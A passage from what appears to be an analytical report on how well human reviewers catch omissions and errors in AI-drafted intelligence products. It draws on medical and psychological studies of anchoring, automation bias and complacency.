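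Fox and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues (2026), who tested whether 12 radiologists could find missing words in reports. The gaps could be detected from the report alone, which makes this an easier task. The radiologists caught 61.8 per cent on average, but individual rates ranged from 42 to 92 per cent. An agency's average catch rate could hide similar differences, with some editors catching twice as much as others.

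MEDEC, a test set by Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), is the nearest comparison for false statements. Each text contains either no error or one piece of wrong clinical content. Two physicians judged whether texts contained an error, and one was right 81 per cent of the time, the other 69 per cent. These figures include error-free texts correctly judged to be clean, so they aren't catch rates.

| Study | What the reviewers looked for | What they had to go on | Result |
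|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two objective errors and two omissions in drafted replies | The patient's message | 25–35% of physicians caught each flaw |
| Bedi and colleagues | Omissions in medical summaries | The source document | 50.4% of omissions found |
| Shen and colleagues | Missing words in radiology reports | The report itself | 61.8% on average, range 42–92% |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Wrong content in clinical texts | The text, with no source document | 81% and 69% of texts judged correctly |

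None of the people in these studies was an intelligence analyst. The medical material was also much smaller than a typical source file. Reviewers of a doctor's note can check for fairly standard contents, such as allergies and current medicines, but an item on a strike has no such list to check against.

The result from Bedi and colleagues is the most discouraging for intelligence agencies because it suggests that giving reviewers the source only partly solves the problem. Clinicians had the missing information in front of them and still failed to identify about half of it. Some may not have read the relevant passage, and others may have read it without noticing that the summary omitted it or that it mattered.

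The same thing could happen to the reviewer with 160 uncited reports. The earlier calculation assumed that she would recognise an important report as soon as she opened it. If she recognises each one only half the time, her chance of finding at least one problem falls from 24 to about 12 per cent when she opens 20 reports, and from 75 to about 44 per cent when she opens 80. Even if she opens all 160, she has a 25 per cent chance of missing both important reports. The one-half rate is an assumption borrowed from medicine, and recognition may be harder in intelligence, where the speakers in an intercept may call the pay offer "the other matter".

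### How common are omissions in AI drafts?

A low catch rate matters less if drafts seldom leave out anything important. There seems to be no published figure for how often AI-drafted intelligence reports omit something important, but researchers have audited a good deal of medical text. Much of it comes from AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists published audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors. In one of these audits, Anderson and colleagues ran 14 simulated consultations through five products, and 76.3 per cent of the errors were omissions. But when Fox and colleagues examined 565 notes from three products, only 23.1 per cent of the failures they verified were omissions.

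The share of errors that are omissions depends on how many other errors there are, so it would rise if the notes no longer contained invented material, even if they left out just as much as before. The share of notes that contain an omission is more useful, and the results for it are closer together. Fox and colleagues verified at least one omission in 15.4 per cent of notes, and a pilot by Taylor and colleagues found accidental omissions in 18 per cent.

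In the pilot, physicians assessed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations. They had heard what the patient said, much as an analyst might have read the source file. The 18 per cent figure reflects only the omissions they noticed. If they missed half, as clinicians did in the study by Bedi and colleagues, the true figure would be considerably higher.

Some studies count omissions by sentence and get much lower rates. According to the *One note in three* paper, Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check AI-written notes and found that 3.45 per cent of sentences in the transcripts contained something the note had wrongly left out. Bedi and colleagues cite this as the low end of published omission rates. The high end they cite is 47 per cent, from a study by Williams and colleagues that counted by patient encounter. A transcript contains many sentences, so the rate per sentence can look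 small even when many notes have an omission.

The number of omissions found depends at least as much on the standard for an omission as on the unit counted. In the census of 565 notes, two language models were instructed to refute each candidate error, and the error counted only if it survived. Fox and colleagues then reran part of this work with the harsher model and the same evidence but a more lenient instruction. The share of candidates the model upheld, which included all kinds of error, rose from 9.3 to 79 per cent. The 15.4 per cent is therefore a strict count and probably a low one. A physician on the team also reviewed nine important candidates that the models had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine failures.

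Longer sources and heavier compression probably increase omissions too. Bedi and colleagues used a language model to label source sentences that belonged in a good summary but were missing from the AI's version. These sentences made up 9.3 per cent of the source for X-ray findings, which were about eight sentences long and which the AI shortened only slightly. They made up 61 per cent for hospital records of about 360 sentences, which the AI cut to a tenth of their length. The figure was 43.5 per cent for research articles, which the AI compressed even more, so omissions don't always rise with compression.

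A summary of about 36 sentences has no room for everything in a record, so the 61 per cent can't mean that the AI made over 200 serious mistakes per record. A briefing item that reduces 200 reports to a few paragraphs also has to leave out nearly everything, which makes it hard for an intelligence reviewer to spot the one or two omissions that matter among thousands that are appropriate.

### Do experts agree on what is missing?

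Experts often disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that suggests possible omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians independently reviewed its ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84, so they disagreed on about half of the omissions that either one confirmed.

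The problem is real despite the disagreement, since both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. But a catch rate depends on who judges what counts as an omission. If the analyst on the strike item thinks the army's role is essential and her manager thinks it is a distraction, she would count his leaving it out as a failure, while he would consider it good editing. An agency that wants to measure its reviewers has to decide who says what belonged in the item, preferably before that person has seen the draft.

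Before an agency could say that AI drafts leave out more than its analysts' own drafts, it would have to audit both against the source file in the same way, because people's drafts may also omit facts. In a study of language models that check notes, Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 reference notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Notes in the larger of the two collections averaged 10.7 material discrepancies, and missing facts were the most common kind across both collections. No person checked most of these findings, so the counts may be too high, and a good note can properly leave out some of what the patient said.

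## Does reading the draft first change what the reviewer concludes?

A reviewer who opens the item on the dockers' strike reads "at least two more weeks" before she has thought about how long the strike will last, so she makes any estimate of her own with that figure already in mind. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull of a first figure, wording or framing on later judgement.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

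One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible answer and stop too soon. Tversky and Kahneman also gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough, since the correct answer is 40,320.

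The other explanation is selective recall. A reviewer who considers whether the strike could last two more weeks thinks of facts that fit, such as the union's angry speeches and last year's failed talks. These facts then come to mind most easily when she makes her own estimate. Thinking for longer should help if the problem is insufficient adjustment, but if it is selective recall, going over the same facts may only make her more confident.

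The usual measure is the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995. It is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36.

An agency could measure its own reviewers by giving two groups the same source file and drafts that differ only in one number. Suppose one draft says there is a 70 per cent chance that the strike will last another two weeks, and the other says 30 per cent. If the groups' median answers are 58 and 42 per cent, the index is

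(58 − 42)/(70 − 30) = 16/40 = 0.4.

An index of 0 would mean that the draft's number had no effect on reviewers' estimates, and an index of 1 would mean that the two groups' estimates differed as much as the drafts did. If reviewers with no draft would have said 50 per cent, an index of 0.4 means that each group moved two-fifths of the way from there towards its draft's number. On ODNI's scale, 58 per cent is "likely" and 42 per cent is "unlikely", so the president could read opposite forecasts based on the same forty reports.

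Reviewers can reasonably move some way towards a draft's conclusions, because a draft normally reflects the reporting, whereas the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. A reviewer who knows less than the drafter should give the draft some weight. Anchoring does harm when a bad draft shifts reviewers' conclusions about as much as a good one does.

### What does a draft fix in advance?

A draft can determine the estimate, how the question is framed and which evidence is included before a reviewer starts work. Of these, the estimate is the easiest to see and change. If the draft says two weeks and a manager thinks that is too long, he can write "one week" and defend his figure.

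The draft's framing is harder to notice. Suppose the draft treats the strike as a pay dispute and discusses only the offer and the union's demands. If the dockers are also protesting against the arrest of a colleague, a pay deal might not bring them back to work. Even if the manager shortens the paragraphs, lowers the estimate and corrects the grammar, the item will still cover only pay.

Most editing also leaves the draft's selection of evidence unchanged. The manager can cut a report that the draft cites or give it less weight, but editing the prose will not add the union leader's call, which the draft left out.

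The anchoring index can therefore miss much of a draft's influence. If two groups of reviewers rejected both drafts' numbers and agreed on 50 per cent, the index would be 0, even if every reviewer had considered only pay.

### What happens when people write with a slanted model?

Experiments on co-writing suggest that people often keep a model's framing while changing its words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

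Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 of these sessions to see which topics people wrote about. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, the odds that it would appear in their post were about four times higher. The odds that they would write about it in their own words were 1.65 times higher. Part of this association may exist because the model based its suggestions on what people had already typed. But people with the positive assistant wrote about different topics from people with the critical one, which is hard to explain unless the suggestions had some effect.

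Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had used a similar assistant. Some changed "however" to "but" or shortened a sentence. One deleted "overall" from the claim that overall, social media is good for society, which weakened the claim without changing the subject. Another said of the edited text, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." People felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the model suggested.

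In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found a similar shift among 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

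Digital Watch also reports that ready-made arguments moved people's opinions less than suggestions did. The researchers think this is because people who accept suggestions partly write the biased view themselves. A manager reading a finished AI draft is more like someone reading ready-made arguments, so the effect on him may be smaller. An analyst who lets a model complete her paragraphs is closer to the people in these experiments, though unlike them she has reports to check the text against.

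Writers may keep AI-assisted text even when they can see how the model has changed it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs on political issues with and without AI. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when the researchers pointed the distortions out. An analyst might similarly notice that a draft sounds more certain than the reporting and approve it anyway because it reads well.

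### How much do people change an AI draft?

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit research paper abstracts. Some received the published abstract and others a version written by a language model, and all could consult excerpts from the paper. When they weren't told who had written the text, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI versions. They also found the AI versions more readable, and they edited text less when they found it readable.

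Reviewers accepted 71 per cent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 per cent of the edited human ones, a difference that was not significant. So the lighter editing did not produce noticeably worse abstracts. But the experiment did not test whether people found factual errors, and an abstract can read well and still misreport a result. Participants with doctorates edited the AI versions more heavily than the human ones, so experienced analysts may be less easily satisfied by good prose than the average participant.

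Clinicians at a Dutch university hospital tried AI-drafted replies to patient messages in their normal work for 16 weeks in 2024. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed the 919 replies the clinicians sent. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases (58 per cent) and from a blank page in the rest. In 227 cases they kept enough of the draft to pass the researchers' threshold of a 10 per cent match. The median word overlap between draft and reply in those cases was 86 per cent.

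That figure covers only a quarter of the replies, so it doesn't show that clinicians approved most drafts almost unchanged. Clinicians also chose which drafts to keep, and they probably kept the better ones. When they kept much of the draft, they took a median of 53 seconds to begin writing, compared with 34 seconds with a blank page. They presumably spent some of the extra time reading the draft.

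Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether an edit matters. The two-sentence strike draft contains 18 words. Changing "halted" to "stopped" keeps 17, or 94 per cent, and leaves the false statement in place. Changing "halted all exports" to "halved exports" corrects the statement and keeps 16, or 89 per cent. In a draft of several hundred words, both scores would be close to 100 per cent.

Another reason light editing is weak evidence of ratification is that a good draft needs few changes. Suppose half of an office's reviewers check drafts properly and the other half ratify them. Eighty of every 100 drafts are sound, and the careful reviewers correct half of the flawed ones. The careful reviewers therefore leave 90 drafts in 100 unchanged, while the others leave all 100 unchanged. If a supervisor picks an unchanged draft at random, the chance that its reviewer ratified it is 100/190, or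 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a draft picked without looking at the edits.

Unchanged text is better evidence of ratification when drafts are poor. If only 20 drafts in 100 were sound, the careful reviewers would leave 60 unchanged and the chance of ratification would rise to 100/160, or 63 per cent. The supervisor therefore needs to know how good the drafts were before she can learn much from how little reviewers changed.

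### Does it help to judge before seeing the machine's answer?

If the draft anchors reviewers, reading order should matter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 people who rated four products on five-point scales. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were each positive or negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

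The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence either way. This is fairly encouraging for agencies, because it suggests that raw material can still change the mind of someone who read the summary first. But four blunt camera reviews are much easier to absorb than forty intelligence reports, and an analyst who opens only the reports cited in the draft sees only what the model selected.

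*Bias by Necessity* (2026) found a similar effect with numbers. In one experiment, people estimated quantities after seeing an anchor and some background information. Their estimates covered an average of 68 per cent of the distance from the anchor to the correct answer when the background came first, but 51 per cent when the anchor came first. The paper's stated effect size is smaller than its averages and spreads imply, so the exact gap may not be reliable.

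The most relevant test had experts do a task from their own work. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answer at once agreed 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first.

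The AI flagged a finding if its estimated probability was at least 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20 per cent of the findings just below this threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25 and 40 per cent. The AI's estimates just above and below the threshold were nearly the same, so the flag itself seems to have influenced the radiologists. The word "likely" could have the same effect in a draft, since ODNI's scale allows it from 55 per cent and a model might use it for a 56 per cent chance.

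But judging first did not make the radiologists noticeably more accurate. They were 90 per cent accurate overall, compared with 91 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answers at once and 94 per cent for the AI alone. After seeing the AI's answers, they changed their minds in only about 5 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with it. They seem to have anchored on their own first diagnoses. Requiring reviewers to judge first could cause the same problem in an agency whenever the draft is better than the reviewer's first judgment.

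In other studies, people changed their first answers more readily. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI's answer. They switched in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed, even though the AI was biased. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave percentage estimates, and on average they moved about halfway from their own figure to the AI's. They may have moved so much further than the radiologists because an expert can adjust a percentage without admitting that she was wrong, while the radiologists had to reverse a yes or a no.

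Other medical evidence suggests that the order may make little difference to the result. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases when they consulted the AI first and 82 per cent when they consulted it second, not a significant difference. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. It concludes that making their own judgement first can improve how people use the AI's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell when the AI is more likely to be right.

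Seeing an answer in the draft may also make people less willing to leave a question open. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with neither AI advice nor money at stake withheld judgement about 35 per cent of the time. People given AI advice did so 1 per cent of the time, or 7 per cent if they had money at stake. For the strike item, this could matter more than a shift of a few points. An analyst who reads "at least two more weeks" may never write down that she doesn't know whether the union has accepted the offer, and so may not go back to the file to check.

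### Are intelligence analysts any different?

There seems to be no public experiment in which intelligence analysts reviewed AI drafts with different estimates. The nearest evidence is a 1989 study by Martin Tolcott and colleagues, *Expert Decisionmaking in Evolving Situations*, which gave US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and then further reports. The analysts gave more weight to reports that supported their first judgement than to reports that contradicted it. They had formed that judgement themselves, so the study shows how first conclusions persist but doesn't measure how much a draft influences its reviewer.

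Valerie Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that US intelligence agents were more likely than college students to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses. The agents were also more confident in their choices. The study used short hypothetical problems, not intelligence reports, but its results are a reason not to assume that training or experience protects people from being influenced by how a draft frames a question.

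Heuer thought first impressions were a serious problem in intelligence because analysts often start with unclear information. He described an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture come slowly into focus. Those who started with the most blurred version needed a sharper picture to recognise it than those who joined at a later, clearer stage, apparently because they had formed wrong guesses early and held on to them. Similarly, an analyst who reads a mistaken draft before the source file might need stronger evidence to see that the strike is ending than a colleague who started with the file.

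Correcting the mistake may not fully remove its effect. Heuer also described an experiment in which researchers gave students invented scores for how well they could tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were invented, the students still partly relied on them when rating their own ability. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that the strike has only halved exports may correct the sentence about exports but keep the pessimistic forecast it had helped support.

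### Don't human first drafts anchor editors too?

Reading the draft first almost certainly changes what the reviewer concludes. Long before AI drafts, Heuer warned that an analyst who takes over a subject can be anchored by her predecessor's estimates. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs, found that advice had similar effects whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. To show that AI drafts are a particular problem, a study would therefore have to find that they influence reviewers more than analysts' drafts do, or that their influence does more damage.

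Reading the draft first could influence reviewers more when AI wrote it, if AI drafts are more polished, since participants in the study by Hazra and colleagues edited readable text less. Deference to machine advice could also increase the effect, although analysts who distrust AI might check its drafts more carefully than a colleague's.

A more important difference is that an analyst's draft can anchor her manager but not her, because she formed her conclusion from the reporting. If a model both selects the reports and writes the draft, the draft can anchor both of them, and the manager then can't consult anyone who formed a conclusion before reading the draft.

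Using the same model throughout an agency could also make colleagues' views less independent. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists agreed with one another more when they saw the AI's answers from the start. Their agreement was 0.55, against 0.49 for those who judged first, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If the energy economists and the country analyst both start from drafts that treat the strike as a pay dispute, the economists may approve the item in coordination because it matches what they have already read. Two human drafters could also share that framing, but they are less likely to if they work separately.

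None of this makes an AI draft worse than an analyst's if the AI draft is right more often. The veterinary AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so relying on it more did them little harm overall. An agency could compare the two by giving reviewers the same source file with either an analyst's draft or a model's. Both drafts would contain the same wrong forecast and omit the same report. If reviewers of the model's draft moved closer to the wrong forecast than reviewers of the analyst's draft, or noticed the omission less often, that would be good evidence that AI drafts anchor reviewers more strongly.

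## When do reviewers trust the machine too much, and when too little?

An anchor can affect people's estimates even when it comes from a wheel of fortune. A reviewer's beliefs about who or what wrote a draft can also affect how she judges it. If the drafting model has been right for weeks, she may read its next item less carefully, or believe it over a report that contradicts it. If she dislikes machine-written text, she may replace a sound item with a worse one of her own.

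Armed forces have trusted machines both too much and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the automated identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The usual practice had been to default to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

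### How automation bias and complacency differ from anchoring

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. For example, an analyst might read the union leader's call about ending the strike on Friday and still believe the draft's forecast of two more weeks. Complacency means checking a machine's output less because it has usually been right. An analyst is complacent if she never opens the source file because the last thirty drafts were fine. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to a machine giving wrong advice and complacency to it giving none.

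Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them largely through attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with monitoring the machine. An analyst with three other drafts waiting and a meeting to prepare for is in much the same position.

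Reviewers can anchor on a draft from any source, but automation bias depends on what they believe about the machine, and complacency depends on their experience with it. An agency could separate these effects by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed draft and telling one group that a model wrote it and the other that a colleague did. If the first group missed more flaws, the likely reason would be its beliefs about machines.

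*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a similar experiment with physicians. The same wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

In research on automation, an "omission error" is a person's failure to act on a problem when the machine gives no alert, and a "commission error" is following wrong advice from the machine. An omission error is easy to confuse with an omission from a draft. If the strike draft leaves out the intercept, the draft contains an omission. The analyst makes what psychologists call an omission error if she then approves the draft because nothing in it prompted her to look further.

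### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid during a simulated flight task with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the correct button when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

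Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had warned the students that it could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none.

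These students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They may have relied on it anyway because checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick. If so, an analyst could say in a survey that she distrusts AI drafts and still approve them without opening the reports.

The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of the events, although people would presumably rely less on an aid that failed so often.

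### Twenty-seven radiologists and twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether professional experience protects people from wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

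| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases. All three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. An agency that looked only at how its reviewers handled sound drafts could easily conclude that its new editors were as good as its veterans.

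The size of the drop is a poor guide to normal practice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, and the correct suggestions may have raised the percentages in the middle column. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The drop could be smaller or larger in intelligence work. An analyst may take more care over an item for the president, but her evidence is spread across forty reports, while the radiologists had all of theirs in a single image.

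Radiologists also notice less when an AI system does not flag a cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of errors. But of these medical results, it is the closest to a draft that leaves out an important report, because the readers had the evidence in front of them and no prompt to look at it.

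### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons along with its answer, which might make a wrong answer easier to check or more persuasive. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

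Reviewers who agree with an AI's wrong answer may have reached it on their own, so agreement is not always evidence of bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. If, for example, 20 per cent of trainees would have chosen the wrong answer unaided and 50 per cent choose it after seeing the suggestion, the suggestion explains only 30 of those 50 percentage points. The same problem arises when an agency finds an error in an approved AI draft, since the analyst might have made the same error in a draft of her own.

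### Who follows the machine in a security task?

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

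People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An agency in its first year of using AI drafts may have many reviewers in the middle group.

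However, switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The better evidence for their interpretation comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, with accuracy rising from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the results for people with the most AI background are less certain.

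Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. An analyst who has followed a country for ten years may therefore be less likely to change their mind because of an AI draft, whether the draft is right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9 per cent. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate the rates at about 8 per cent for the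 cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

The study can't show that training caused the difference, though the result is encouraging for agencies that train their reviewers. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and by then more people had used AI.

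The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they said it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the matched public made almost no distinction. The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the "tested" adviser was not designed to be more accurate. It is sensible for reviewers to rely more on a tested system if the claims about testing are true and apply to the kind of draft they are reading.

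### Can better drafts make review worse?

People have less reason to check a reliable machine. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose a reviewer takes 20 minutes to check a draft properly and catches half of the flawed ones. If 20 per cent of drafts are flawed, she catches one flawed draft for every ten she checks, or one every 3 hours 20 minutes of checking. If a better model reduces the flawed share to 5 per cent, she catches one for every forty, or one every 13 hours 20 minutes. After a month of finding almost nothing, she may start to skim.

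It is sometimes reasonable for reviewers to check less. If one flawed product does less harm than losing 13 hours of analytical work, fully checking every draft isn't worth the time. That may be true of routine background papers, but it was obviously not true of a report that US forces were about to act on by boarding a ship. Complacency is a problem when reviewers base their effort on the model's usual performance and ignore how much harm a mistake in the particular report would do.

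If a share *p* of drafts is flawed and reviewers catch a share *c* of the flawed ones, the share of products that go out flawed is

*p* × (1 − *c*).

If 20 per cent of drafts are flawed and reviewers catch half of those, 10 per cent of all drafts go out flawed. If 5 per cent are flawed and reviewers, having become less careful, catch only 30 per cent of the flawed ones, 3.5 per cent go out flawed. The table shows both cases per 1,000 drafts, with two others for comparison.

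| Flawed drafts per 1,000 | Catch rate | Caught | Released with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

As the last row shows, a large improvement in the drafts outweighs the loss even if reviewers stop catching flaws altogether, but a modest improvement may not. If the flawed share falls only from 20 to 15 per cent while the catch rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, slightly more flawed products reach readers than before.

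With the better model, human review also keeps only 15 flawed products in every 1,000 from reaching readers, compared with 100 with the weaker model. An official who defends AI drafting by pointing to human approval would be relying on a check that hardly changes the result, although the products would be better than before.

The calculation treats all flaws as equally bad. Suppose that 10 of the 100 flawed products released with the weaker model had a serious flaw, such as a wrong main judgement. If the better model eliminates most of the small mistakes and its remaining errors are mainly omissions of important reports, half of its 35 flawed products might have a serious flaw. Readers would then receive 17 or 18 seriously flawed products per 1,000 instead of 10.

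Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI support improved the overall result of breast screening. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Researchers also followed the women between screenings and found no increase in the cancers that appeared later. An intelligence agency has no such natural follow-up. If a strike ends earlier than a report forecast, everyone learns that the forecast was wrong, but possibly nobody learns that the file contained an intercept that would have corrected it.

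Without follow-up, users can work with a poor system for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a system's accuracy across a population. A reviewer who sees a few AI drafts a week has the same difficulty and may not learn which were wrong.

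### When do people reject sound machine work?

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Disuse is easy to overlook in an office that reviews AI drafts, because when a reviewer deletes a correct warning, there may never be any sign that the model was right. Misuse is easier to notice, since a false report that goes out may cause a scandal.

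The West Point study probably overstates how much people distrust AI advice. It reports that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make disuse far more common than over-trust. But the 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and a little under half of all rounds included AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The paper counts 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who sensibly kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

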